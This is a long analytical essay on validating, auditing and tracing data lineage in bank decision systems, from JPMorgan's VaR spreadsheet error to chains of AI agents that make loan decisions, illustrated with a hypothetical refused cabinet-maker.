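Testing the spreadsheet against a hand calculation would have exposed the error within minutes. For a rate that rises from 1.00 to 1.10 per cent, the answer should be 9.5 per cent, but the spreadsheet returns 4.8. US banks already had reason to run such tests, because the Federal Reserve and OCC had warned in SR 11-7 in April 2011 that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. A single test before approval might have missed the error, since people kept changing the formulas and an edit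 in February could invalidate a test from January. The reviewers would have had to repeat the test after every change.

Testing the handoffs would have caught different mistakes. A reviewer can count the positions and total their value before and after each copy, and a missing row will show up as a difference. R-bloggers notes that formulas easily fail to extend to newly added data. But these checks would miss a volatility that is half what it should be, because it is copied unchanged and the totals on both sides agree.

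It is less clear what meeting the conditions of approval would have achieved. Programmers automating the spreadsheet would have had to read its formulas and might have asked why one used a sum, but they might also have copied the sum into the new software. The clearer failing was that the CIO could ignore the conditions and keep using the model. If the approval had expired on a fixed date, the Model Review Group would have had to review the spreadsheets again before the bank could continue using them.

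Independence alone would not have exposed the formula error either, but it affects whether anyone runs the tests that would. The validators sat outside the CIO but relied on its evidence and worked under pressure from its staff, so they provided little of the effective challenge expected under the guidance. Measured risk halved overnight, which suited the traders and gave them no reason to question it. According to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC received reports of the fall but did not pursue it at the time.

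The bank could have detected the problem without opening the spreadsheet, by comparing the VaR with the portfolio's daily results. If true volatility is twice the measured figure, and daily changes follow a bell curve, losses exceed a 95 per cent VaR on about one day in five. That is about 12 breaches over 60 trading days, compared with about three for a sound model. The Model Review Group had asked for only limited testing of this kind before approval. After approval, the daily results depended on the traders' own valuations, which the subcommittee found too favourable, so some of the 12 breaches might not have appeared.

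### What carries over to the loan chain

In the loan chain, the coverage ratio and the lending rule are the method, while the agents, their prompts and the orchestration are the implementation. Validators could approve the threshold of 1.25 and confirm that the risk agent divides correctly, and the cabinet-maker would still be refused. Validating the risk agent provides little evidence about whether the summary it receives is correct.

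The sensitivity test, in which validators add deposits to the second account, is also a test with a known answer, as long as they run it from the statements onwards. If they start from a summary they wrote themselves, they test only whether the risk agent divides correctly.

The bank can also adapt the comparison of totals. An ordinary program could add up the year's deposits in each account from the statements, so the check would not depend on what the retrieval agent reported. The agent would then have to explain each total as sales, rent, a transfer or something else. The $14,400 in the second account would be unexplained, and the application would stop until someone had looked at it. The agent could still put the rent in the wrong category, for example as a transfer between the firm's own accounts. The totals would then agree, but the cash flow would still be too low.

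Conditions of approval are easier to enforce in a chain than in a set of spreadsheets. Suppose the validators approve the chain on condition that the risk agent gets access to the statements by 30 June. The IT department can set the orchestration to stop accepting applications on 1 July unless the validators have confirmed the change. The lending department can still ask for an extension, and someone with enough authority has to be willing to refuse it.

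The loan chain would have met the Model Review Group's main demand, automation, from the start, because nobody in the chain copies anything by hand, but the rent would still have disappeared at the first handoff.

### Where the comparison breaks

The spreadsheet made the same mistake every time. Anyone who opened the right cell could read the faulty formula, and correcting it would have fixed all later calculations. The retrieval agent's omission may occur in some runs and not others, and its prompt contains no instruction to omit rent, so a reviewer can read the whole prompt and find nothing to correct. Validators need only one known answer to check a formula, but they have to estimate an agent's failure rate from repeated runs, as researchers have begun to do in experiments on chains of agents.

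Past results are also harder to correct when AI agents produced them. JPMorgan could restate a quarter's VaR because it still had the positions and prices, and a fixed calculation gives the same result from the same inputs. If a bank discovered that its retrieval agent sometimes missed rent, it could rewrite the prompt and rerun the year's refused applications, but the second run might find the cabinet-maker's rent and miss another firm's. To be confident about any one refusal, the bank would need a loan officer to check the statements.

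JPMorgan's Model Review Group re-examined the spreadsheets because the portfolio had lost billions, and in January 2013 the bank entered into consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC over the affair. The cabinet-maker's refusal causes no such loss, so nothing prompts the validators to re-examine the chain.

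## Citigroup, the Basel data rules and lineage

JPMorgan's task force found the faulty formula by tracing the risk figure back through the spreadsheets that produced it. Such tracing depends on what bankers call lineage, a record of where a piece of data came from and every step that changed it. In January 2013, the month the task force published its findings, international supervisors told the largest banks to reconcile their risk data with its sources. Many of those banks still struggle to do so, and Citigroup has paid more than $500 million in penalties under orders that list data among its failings.

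### What supervisors asked for after the crisis

The standard is the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239 after its document number. The Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common rules, wrote it in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007, when many banks could not add up their risks quickly and accurately across the whole group. Suppose a bank lends to a construction company through one subsidiary, trades derivatives with it through another and holds its bonds in a third. If each subsidiary records the company under a different name, the bank can't work out by the end of the day how much it would lose if the company failed.

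Eleven of the principles address banks and three address supervisors. The largest international banks had until January 2016 to comply. Banks should capture all material exposures, control risk data as tightly as accounting data, compare it with its sources and explain any difference. They may leave information out only if knowing it would not have changed the decision-makers' judgment. Leaving out the cabinet-maker's rent breaks this rule, because including it would have turned the refusal into an approval. The principles also apply to outsourced work, so they still cover a bank that runs its agents on a provider's language model.

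However, the Committee wrote the principles for data that a bank uses to manage its risks as a group, and a refused loan adds nothing to those risks. A bank could therefore meet the completeness principle without recording the rent. Approved loans do enter the totals, probably along with the risk agent's grades, so errors in those files can spread into the reports that the bank's board reads.

The principles assume that an automated step won't overlook things as a clerk might, which no longer holds. The Committee wanted banks to aggregate data "on a largely automated basis" to reduce errors, and to keep people for tasks that need professional judgement. In 2013 an automated step was a fixed program, but the retrieval agent is automated and can still miss things.

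### Ten years of slow progress

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports supervisors' ratings of 31 of the world's largest banks, using data from June 2022. Supervisors found two banks fully compliant with every principle, and no principle that all 31 had fully put into practice. Most of the ratings were "largely" or "fully" compliant, but the average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022. Stricter inspections may explain part of the fall.

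Several banks lacked complete lineage, which made defects in their data harder to find. Banks also tended to rate their own compliance higher than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while running multi-year programmes to repair widespread data problems. Citigroup was one of the 31 banks, but the Committee published no results for individual banks.

The Basel Committee has issued no newer ratings. In its January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, the Committee reported that lineage remains difficult because banks have old systems, data scattered across many places and data flows that keep changing. It said banks' use of AI for this work was still at an early stage.

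### Lineage for single fields

In its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), the European Central Bank (ECB) is more specific, asking for complete and up-to-date lineage "on data attribute level", starting where the data first enters the bank. An attribute is roughly a column in a table, such as "annual income". The ECB presents this as an explanation of existing law rather than a new requirement. Its earlier review of 25 large banks, which began in 2016, had found that none fully followed the Basel principles and that many needed 40 or more working days to produce a monthly risk report.

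The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024) records banks' objections to the level of detail, with replies. Some banks asked to keep documenting data flows between whole systems. Lineage of that type shows that the statement archive feeds the lending system. Attribute-level lineage also shows that the lending system's "cash available" field is the sum of three named columns in the archive minus a fourth. The ECB rejected system-level lineage because it doesn't let a bank find the origin of an error or judge whether its quality checks are in the right places.

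Other banks argued that complete lineage was impossible with hundreds of sources, and proposed to assemble it on request. The ECB replied that this takes too long in a crisis, but it limited the demand to a bank's key risk indicators and the critical data behind them. For these, the bank should document every step from capture to report, the systems involved, any manual work, the quality checks at each step and who is responsible.

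A bank could complete most of that list for the loan chain, because it knows which systems hold the statements, which agent reads them and which department is responsible for the result. But it can't complete the field-by-field part at the first handoff, because the retrieval agent turns the statements' columns into sentences and chooses anew in each run which lines each sentence draws on. The bank can record only that the statements went in and a summary came out, and the ECB considers such coarse lineage insufficient.

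The ECB also expects rules that check whether a value is plausible, for example, whether a percentage lies between 0 and 100. An income of $39,600 would pass any such rule.

### Citigroup's orders

On 7 October 2020 the Federal Reserve issued an order against Citigroup, the parent company, and the OCC issued two against its main bank, Citibank. All three are attached to Citigroup's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors. The Federal Reserve found "significant ongoing deficiencies" in risk management and internal controls, including data quality management and regulatory reporting. Citigroup had also not adequately resolved older problems, including some covered by Federal Reserve orders in 2013 and 2015.

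The Federal Reserve required a four-part data plan from Citigroup. The bank had to set up a group-wide programme to supply timely and accurate data for its capital, liquidity and compliance work. It had to describe how the finished programme would operate and how it would demonstrate that the data was right. It also had to set interim target dates and keep compensating controls in place until the programme worked. Compensating controls are substitute checks that limit the harm from a known weakness, such as having a second person recalculate a figure by hand.

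The OCC (2020) fined Citibank $400 million, citing a "long-standing failure" to establish effective risk management, data governance and internal controls. Some of the problems went back to 2013, according to the operational-risk association ORX. The OCC also wanted a "thorough redesign of data architecture" and newer computer systems, as quoted in FinTech Futures' *Citi to pay $400m OCC fine for risk management failures*.

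Both regulators imposed further penalties in July 2024. The OCC (2024) fined Citibank $75 million for missing milestones and making too little progress, and amended the 2020 order to require the bank to prioritize the repairs. The Federal Reserve added $60.6 million, according to regreport.info's *Shortcomings in data, risk management earn 4th largest Citibank/Citigroup $135.6 million* (2024). In December 2025 the OCC withdrew its 2024 amendment but left the 2020 order in force.

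In its order, the Federal Reserve named the areas where Citigroup needed better data, but it did not identify any wrong number, any faulty report, system or field, or any loss caused by bad data. It did not mention lineage either. The OCC's announcements are just as general. Nobody can tell from these documents whether better lineage would have prevented any particular mistake at Citigroup, whereas JPMorgan's error is known down to the spreadsheet cell.

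The case is better evidence of how long such repairs take. Almost four years after the orders, Citibank had paid $400 million and was still missing its milestones. A bank that launches a chain of agents and intends to add the lineage later may therefore run the chain for years without it. The demand for compensating controls suits that situation because the bank can check summaries against statements from the first day.

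### One figure followed backwards

People usually draw lineage as a graph, in which arrows connect pieces of data with the steps that changed them. Each time a step runs, software records the identity and version of every input, the version of the program, the time, and the identity of every output. For the cabinet-maker's application, the graph looks like this, with the steps in parentheses:

```
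Statements, account 1 --+
Statements, account 2 --+--> (retrieval agent) --> Summary: $39,600
Last annual accounts ---+                                |

v
             Profile: 1.10, grade 6 <------------- (risk agent)
                       |
                       v
Lending rule: 1.25 --> (decision agent) --> Decline
```

If an account statement turns out to be wrong, an analyst can follow the arrows forwards to find every summary, rating and decision that may need correcting. The analyst can also follow them backwards from a doubtful decision to find everything it could have depended on.

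The analyst traces "decline" back first to the ratio of 1.10, which is $39,600 divided by $36,000. The $36,000 comes from the loan terms, and the risk agent took the $39,600 from the summary. The summary draws on three documents with perhaps several hundred lines between them, and no arrow connects the figure to a particular line. The trail leads to the right documents, but the analyst has to read them all to check the figure.

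The analyst could trace the figure further if an ordinary program had calculated it, for example by adding up all deposits marked as income and subtracting the firm's costs. The code would show which columns the program used and what it did with each one. Running the same version on the same statements would give the same figure, which would confirm that the record is right. If a programmer had forgotten the second account, the analyst could see the omission in the code and would know that every applicant with two accounts had the same problem.

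Even then, lineage doesn't show that the calculation makes sense. JPMorgan's spreadsheet could have had perfect lineage and still divided by the sum instead of the average. But lineage would have helped a doubtful reviewer quickly find the cell with the mistake.

### A standard vocabulary

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such graphs called PROV, short for provenance. Its three basic terms are entity, activity and agent, and named relations connect them. An entity is a thing whose origin someone wants to record, such as a file or a single figure. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which in PROV can be a person or an organisation as well as software, bears some responsibility for an activity.

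| Relation in PROV | Example from the loan chain |
|---|---|
| used | Monday's summarising run used the statements of the second account |
| wasGeneratedBy | The summary came out of that run |
| wasAssociatedWith | The retrieval agent carried out the run |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The retrieval agent worked for the lending department |
| wasDerivedFrom | The summary's account of the low balance rests on the second account's statements |

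The W3C kept "used" separate from "wasDerivedFrom". An activity may use one entity and produce another without the second being derived from the first. Logging software can record use automatically by registering which files went into the agent's prompt. To record derivation, someone must know what happened inside the step. A programmer can learn this from a fixed program's code, but nobody can learn it for the retrieval agent. Software that adds a "wasDerivedFrom" arrow for every document in a prompt therefore records derivations that nobody has established. In this case, it would connect the $39,600 figure to statements whose rent payments the agent had ignored.

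*PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extended the vocabulary to agents built on language models. It added separate entries for the AI agent, the tools it runs and each call to the language model, together with the prompt and the response. These entries join the same graph as the ordinary data steps, so an analyst can start from a strange result and work back to the prompt behind it. The team tested its open-source software on a scientific workflow that ran across several computing sites, and showed that the stored graph could be used for this kind of tracing. Such a graph cannot establish whether an agent read its prompt correctly.

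In a later paper, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), Souza and colleagues built an agent that answers questions about provenance records in everyday language. An auditor who can't write database queries would find that useful, but would then depend on a second language model to read the graph correctly.

### The same graph for a right and a wrong answer

Suppose the retrieval agent misses the rent on Monday but includes it when someone runs the application again on Tuesday. Apart from the times, the two runs leave identical graphs up to the summary, with the same three documents, prompt and language model version. But one summary contains $39,600 and the other $54,000. A reviewer with only Monday's graph can prove that the second account's statements entered the agent's input, and could easily conclude that the agent had included the rent.

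The statements did have some influence on Monday. The agent described the second account as having a low balance and few movements, which it could only have learned from them. But they didn't affect the cash figure, and an arrow between two documents can't show which parts of one were influenced by the other.

To measure influence, the bank has to change the agent's inputs. It can run the retrieval agent twenty times with the second account's statements and twenty times without them, then compare the cash figures. If the figures are $39,600 either way, the agent isn't using those deposits. As with the validators' sensitivity tests, a single pair of runs would not be enough. Even forty runs show only how the agent tends to behave now, so they can't establish what it did on Monday.

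The bank could instead ask the agent why it left out the rent. The agent would generate a new explanation, which may sound convincing even if it doesn't match what happened in the earlier run.

Influence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An agent that counted the rent twice would report $68,400, which is wrong by $14,400, and a ratio of 1.90. Removing the statements would change the figure a lot, so the agent would pass a test of influence despite the error.

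### Checks at the first handoff

The bank can recover much of the missing lineage by having the retrieval agent fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing a page of prose. Each amount comes with a pointer to the account, date and line it came from. An ordinary program then opens each line and confirms that the amount is there. This gives the bank roughly the field-level lineage that the ECB wants, and improves on links that an analyst has to click.

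Pointers cover only what the agent reported. A field for "other income" helps because the agent must enter something, but if it enters "none", there is no line to point to. To catch omissions, the bank also needs the comparison of deposit totals suggested by the JPMorgan case.

That comparison needs a margin for small differences, or it would stop nearly every application, but the bank has to choose the margin carefully. Suppose the firm's deposits total $900,000 a year and the bank tolerates a gap of 2 per cent. Up to $18,000 could then go unexplained, which is more than the year's rent. If the bank instead applies the 2 per cent to each account separately, the rent exceeds the margin, because it makes up most of the second account's deposits.

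This comparison misses rent labelled as a transfer between the firm's own accounts, but another fixed rule can catch it. A real transfer leaves one account and arrives in the other, so a program can look for a withdrawal of the same amount at about the same time. The tenant's $1,200 has no matching withdrawal in the firm's other account. The rule will also stop some honest applications, such as those from firms that moved money from an account at another bank, and someone then has to look at the file.

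Finally, the bank should store both what the retrieval agent sent and what the risk agent received, because orchestration software may shorten or reformat text in between. A program can compare the two copies and report any change. In the cabinet-maker's case they would match, so an investigator would know that the rent had disappeared before the handoff. The bank would need to keep considerably more than these two copies to rebuild the whole decision later.

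Each check catches different mistakes:

| What goes wrong | Source pointers | Totals per account | Matching of transfers | Both copies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a payment | Caught | Caught if the sum exceeds the deposits | Missed | Missed |
| The agent leaves out the rent | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The agent calls the rent a transfer | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
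| The software cuts off the end of the form | Missed | Missed if the check ran before the cut | Missed | Caught |
| The agent counts the owner's savings as sales | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The mistake in the last row would favour the applicant. Suppose the owner of another firm pays $20,000 of personal savings into its account shortly before applying, and the agent reports the money as sales. The pointer leads to a real deposit and the totals agree. Because the agent never labelled the payment a transfer, no program checks for a matching withdrawal. A loan officer reading the statement might notice that the money came from someone with the owner's surname and ask about it.

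## Auditors' reports on outside service providers

The bank can check the first handoff itself because it operates the retrieval agent and holds the statements. It could instead buy this step from a data vendor, which would collect an applicant's statements from every bank where the firm has an account and use its own agent to write the one-page summary. That agent would run on a provider's language model, so the risk agent would depend on two outside companies for its summary of the cabinet-maker's statements.

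Financial auditors have long faced the same difficulty. When a company outsources its payroll, the wage figures in its accounts depend on another company's computers and staff. The auditor can test the figures the payroll company returns, or rely on a second auditor's report on that company's controls.

### Tests of accuracy and completeness

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who uses information the company produced to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. The auditor also has to judge whether the information is detailed enough for the audit.

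An auditor tests a summary's accuracy by picking items from it and looking for them in the statements, and tests its completeness by picking deposits from the statements and looking for them in the summary. Only the completeness test can find the missing rent, and a bank's validators can apply it to a chain of agents without changing anything.

In June 2024 the PCAOB added paragraph .10A, which covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The auditor must understand the source and how the company received and processed the information, then test whether the company modified it or test the controls over those steps. According to the PCAOB (2025), the paragraph applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for many companies the 2026 audit is the first under it.

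Buying the summary from a vendor could therefore weaken the audit. The auditor tests a summary for completeness if the bank's own agent wrote it, but checks a vendor's summary for changes the bank made after receiving it. Here there were none, because the rent was dropped at the vendor, before the bank received the summary. The auditor still has to judge whether the summary is reliable, but auditors generally treat evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than a company's own. That would favour the vendor's summary for a reason unrelated to its quality.

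Auditors also find these duties hard to carry out. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, told the PCAOB that some members doubted they could comply with the new paragraph (CAQ (2025)). The PCAOB responded with a policy statement and examples. Radical Compliance's undated post *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* describes a PCAOB report in which inspectors found "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" in how auditors tested data from clients and third parties.

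### Reports on design and reports on operation

A payroll company may have hundreds of customers and can't admit an auditor from each, so it hires one auditor to examine its controls and gives the report to its customers and their auditors. The international standard for these reports is ISAE 3402, which is available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). The US equivalent is a SOC 1 report, according to Open Security Architecture's *ISAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation*. In the loan chain, the data vendor is the service organisation, the bank is the user entity, and the model provider, which supplies the vendor, is a subservice organisation.

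In a type 1 report, the auditor concludes that the vendor has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of one date. In a type 2 report, the auditor covers a whole period, also concludes whether the controls worked, and lists the tests and their results. Suppose the vendor requires an employee to compare 50 summaries with the statements each month. A bank that reads a type 1 report as of 31 March learns that this rule exists and makes sense. If it reads a type 2 report on the year to 31 March, it also learns whether the employee made the comparisons.

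Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing a company's internal controls, a type 1 report, which covers only the design of controls, is no evidence that they worked. The same should hold when a bank chooses a vendor, especially since a new AI company may have only a type 1 report to offer.

A type 2 report still covers controls, not individual summaries. An auditor working under ISAE 3402 doesn't report on a customer's transactions, so the cabinet-maker's summary could be wrong without making the report wrong. The standard also applies only to controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, and a control against overlooked income matters mainly for refused loans, which never reach the bank's books.

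The report also goes out of date. If the period it covers ends in June and the bank's financial year ends in December, the bank's auditor should ask whether the vendor has changed its controls since June. AS 2201 lists signs of such changes, including notices from the vendor, changes in its reports and errors in its processing. The bank can tell its auditor only about changes it knows of, so its contract should require the vendor to announce every change of prompt or language model.

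### Where carve-outs leave a gap

The vendor's report can cover its own supplier, the model provider, in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the vendor describes the provider's controls alongside its own, and the auditor examines both. Under the carve-out method, the vendor describes what the provider does but leaves out its controls, so the auditor doesn't examine them. The auditor still tests how the vendor monitors the provider, though that monitoring may be no more than reading the provider's own report. In US reports, the vendor must also state what kinds of controls it expects the provider to have, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* by Schneider Downs, an accounting firm that sells such examinations.

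Service organisations make assumptions about their customers too. A payroll company may assume that its customers will tell it when an employee leaves, because otherwise it would keep paying that person. Accountants call these duties complementary user entity controls, and the service organisation has to list any that it needs in order to meet its stated objectives.

With a carve-out at each level, the reports on the loan chain might look like this:

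| Report on | What the auditor tests | What the auditor leaves out | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Access to its systems; approval of new model versions | The cloud company that hosts the model | Test the model on its own task |
| Data vendor | All statements reach the agent; the summary reaches the bank unaltered | The model provider | Check summaries for missing income |
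| Bank's lending (by internal audit) | The rating and the lending rule | The vendor, because it has its own report | |

All three auditors could find nothing wrong. The second account's statements reached the vendor's agent, and the summary reached the bank word for word. The auditors covered the summary's delivery at the first handoff, but nobody tested whether it contained all the income in the statements. The provider left that test to the vendor, the vendor left it to the bank, and the bank thought the vendor's report covered it.

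A careful reader could discover this from the documents alone. Under AS 2201, if a service organisation's objectives depend on customers' controls, the auditor should check that the company being audited applies them. The bank could list every customer control that the vendor's and provider's reports assume, with the test that covers it and the date of the last test. "Check summaries for missing income" would have no test beside it. AS 2201 suggests one that fits, which is to examine how the company reconciles the outside firm's output with source documents. To do this reconciliation, the bank needs the statements as well as the summary.

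Many financial firms may not be doing what their suppliers assume. *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) surveyed 261 compliance staff and was published by ACA Group, which sells compliance services. Sixty per cent reported continuous human review of AI output, but only 38 per cent had a formal programme to test it, and 51 per cent were confident they could produce records of their oversight at short notice.

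The inclusive method would bring the provider's controls into the vendor's report, but a small vendor can't easily persuade a large provider to let the vendor's auditor in. *A new frontier*, an article in the Journal of Accountancy, the magazine of the main US accountants' body, notes that AI developers rarely give such access. The inclusive method also wouldn't close the gap in the table, because the provider doesn't know what a complete summary of a joiner's accounts looks like.

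The bank would gain more by changing the vendor's control objectives, which are the aims the auditor tests the controls against. The vendor writes these unless a law or another body specifies them. The bank can require in the contract that one objective read "summaries include all regular income shown in the statements". The vendor then needs a control that achieves this objective, and its auditor has to test that control.

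### Relying on an unchanged program

Auditors test some automated controls on very few cases. If a program blocks any loan above a loan officer's limit, an auditor may try one loan below the limit and one above it, and stop if the program handles both correctly. Ten more loans would add little evidence, because a fixed program treats similar cases alike. AUASB (2021), a text from Australia's auditing standard-setter, lists the consistent application of predefined business rules as a general benefit of information technology.

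Under AS 2201, the auditor can also carry the result into later years, which accountants call benchmarking. The auditor tests the program once to set a baseline. In the next audit, the auditor confirms that nobody has changed the program and that the company still controls program changes, access and computer operations, and may then conclude, without repeating the original tests, that the program still works. AS 2201 sets no time limit. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy that sells this kind of testing, considers three years a usual interval before a new baseline and warns that high-risk areas such as revenue may not qualify.

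The retrieval agent fails the first condition for this treatment, consistency. The PCAOB allows benchmarking because fully automated controls don't break down through human failure. But the agent's results can vary even when its software hasn't changed, as a clerk's can. Auditors don't infer from one correct reconciliation that a clerk did all twelve correctly. *ISA 330*, the international standard on responding to risks, requires them to find out how consistently a control was applied during the period.

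It is also hard to show that the agent hasn't changed. AS 2201 suggests checking when a program was last compiled, and notes that a program's results may depend on other files, such as a table of interest rates. The agent depends on its prompt, tools, orchestration and language model. The bank or vendor can record changes to the first three, but the provider controls the model and can alter what the agent does without changing any file at the bank. Researchers have measured this effect in loan decisions.

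The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the supplier doesn't let customers modify the source code, because changes are unlikely. Customers can't modify a hosted language model either, but the provider can, so customers' lack of access doesn't make changes unlikely. A contract for a fixed model version would help with updates, but the model's output could still differ between runs.

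The bank can still use benchmarking for the fixed programs around the agent. The program that adds up deposits per account and stops the application when money is unexplained does the same thing each time. An auditor can test it thoroughly once, then rely on it to check every application as long as it is unchanged. The auditor would need other evidence about mistakes the program can't catch, such as an owner's savings reported as sales.

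### How many tests an agent needs

Where auditors can't assume consistency, they can test a random sample. If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, the chance of 58 passes in a row is 5.1 per cent, and the chance of 59 is 4.8 per cent. So if the bank runs 59 tests and sees no failure, it can have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, because a rate of 5 per cent or more would produce that result less than one time in twenty.

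The number of tests needed grows quickly as the bank asks for a lower failure rate. The table assumes that a loan officer needs an hour per file to work out the correct cash flow and the bank handles 1,000 applications a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, all passed | Loan officer's time | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 hours | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 8 weeks | 10 |
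| 0.1% | 2,995 | 80 weeks | 1 |

For the last row, the bank would need three years of applications. The figures assume that no test fails. A bank that decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 93 tests instead of 59 for the first row, and 473 instead of 299 for the second.

The calculation applies to only one fixed system. If someone edits the prompt, changes the orchestration or switches to a new language model, the bank has to restart its count from zero. The loan officer's answers remain correct, so the bank can test the new version on the same files with little extra work. But if developers have adjusted the prompt until the system got those files right, the files no longer represent future applications, and the bank needs new ones.

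The way the bank chooses files can also invalidate the result. Under AS 1105, an auditor can't project results from hand-picked items to everything else, so the bank can't use 299 files that the lending department considers typical. It also can't use 299 runs on the cabinet-maker's file, because those measure how often the agent misses this one firm's rent. If the bank draws its sample from shops and then begins lending to farms, the result doesn't cover the farms.

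The result is also worthless if testers check the rating against the summary instead of the statements. Testers also must not rerun a failed case until it passes, or continue the same count after fixing a fault.

Even a valid result is an average, so it may hide a group of applicants the agent treats badly. Suppose 3 per cent of applicants receive rent in a second account and the agent misses it every time. The overall failure rate is 3 per cent, so "below 5 per cent" is true, and a random sample of 59 has a one-in-six chance of including no such firm. To learn about these firms, the bank has to sample them separately, with another 59 tests for the same level of confidence.

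### AI-specific assurance in 2026

Accountants now sell several services designed for AI, and most public information about them comes from the sellers. The most established is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage their AI. Aprio (2026), an accounting firm that sells these certificates, describes them as independent validation of an organisation's AI management system, so the certificates don't cover individual loan decisions.

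A newer standard, AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), applies to individual agents and systems of agents. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells the assessments, auditors review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC attacks it with thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman (2026), another seller, adds that AIUC repeats the behavioural tests every quarter. This assessment comes closer to examining the system's decisions than ISO 42001 does, and quarterly tests suit a product that changes often. But AIUC devised the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and accredits the auditors, so its independence deserves scrutiny. AIUC also insures agents, which may give it some reason to be strict, since it could have to pay when an agent it certified fails.

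KPMG had one of its own agents certified. More than 900 tests, including attempts to trick the agent and to make it invent facts, revealed no critical or major vulnerability, CFO Dive reports. The testers chose the cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary work. The same number of cases drawn at random from that work, with no failures of any kind, would have given KPMG 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.33 per cent. None of the named tests checks whether a true summary leaves something out.

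In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's guide for professionals, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), says the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report on a service provider's controls over matters such as security. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and has invited comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

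Other bodies have written guidance for companies that use AI. COSO, a committee whose control framework many US companies follow, applied that framework to generative AI in February 2026. COSO (2026) lists frequent configuration changes as a risk and treats orchestration as a separate type of use with its own controls. That guidance concerns how a company manages its AI, while FEI, an association of finance executives, puts more weight on results. FEI (2026) recommends four checks on AI output: comparison with known correct answers, human review, a second model and data analysis. The comparison with known answers is the most likely of the four to find the rent, provided the answers come from the statements. For auditors, the PCAOB's AS 1105 makes no exception for information that an agent produced.

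The large audit firms have their own methods. PwC, which sells validation, proposes in *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) to test each agent and then the assembled system, with a separate inventory entry for each. It would reassess an agent whenever a bank reuses it elsewhere. Testing the assembled system covers interactions between agents, so it could reveal that the risk agent never sees the statements. PwC says validating a bank's risk model usually takes one to three months. A provider may release another version in that time. PwC gives no results from applying the method. Deloitte (2026) sells model validation and help with SOC reports, and says it assesses what clients' AI "actually does".

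A bank that wants outside evidence about decisions could instead order an agreed-upon-procedures report, in which an accountant carries out specified tests and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promotes the firm's own reports of this type on the grounds that SOC reports were not designed to validate AI accuracy. The bank could ask the accountant to check the summary for each of 299 randomly chosen applications against the statements. If the accountant found two summaries with missing income, the report would give that number, and the bank would have to decide whether it was low enough.

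## Loan-decision experiments on reproducing past decisions

An accountant who checks 299 random applications learns how often the chain fails, but not how it came to refuse the cabinet-maker. If an examiner asks about that refusal six months later, the bank can reconstruct the decision, using stored records to establish how the chain reached it, or replay it, running the chain again on the old statements to see whether it still refuses. Replaying a scorecard takes seconds. In four studies published in August 2026, Han tested how well replay works when language models make the decisions.

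### The verifiability gap

Han compares what a bank has to prove about a decision with what it can prove. The verifiability gap is the evidence that a delegated decision requires, less the evidence the bank has kept:

G = [ρ(A) − V]₊

A is the authority the bank gave the system, ρ(A) is the verification that this authority requires, and V is the verification that the stored evidence allows. The small plus sign sets negative results to zero, so surplus evidence doesn't count. The gap is calculated for a single decision and depends on who is asking, what standard they apply and how long after the decision they ask. The cabinet-maker's file might satisfy an internal auditor who wants to know which agent wrote the summary, but not an examiner who wants to know why the rent is missing.

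Evidence can support a decision in two ways. Explainability is a faithful link from the decision back to its inputs and rules, and reproducibility is the ability to rebuild the process. The bank largely controls explainability because it chooses what to store, but reproducibility also depends on the provider. Neither shows that the decision was right, since a bank could hold complete evidence of how it decided to refuse the cabinet-maker and still have been wrong to refuse.

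The paper is a single-author preprint. It measures only reproducibility, so none of the studies quantifies the gap itself. Han also leaves four of the paper's seven propositions for later field research, including the claim that the evidence a bank can keep limits how much authority it can defensibly delegate.

| Study | What Han ran | Cases | Chain of agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four releases of Claude Opus; also Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and Llama 3.2 | 32 constructed | Only in one comparison, with ten agents |
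| 2 | Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 32 | Yes, up to 50 agents |
| 3 | Two versions of a statistical credit model | 1,937 real | No, and no language model |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 | 32 of the real ones | Yes, up to 50 agents |

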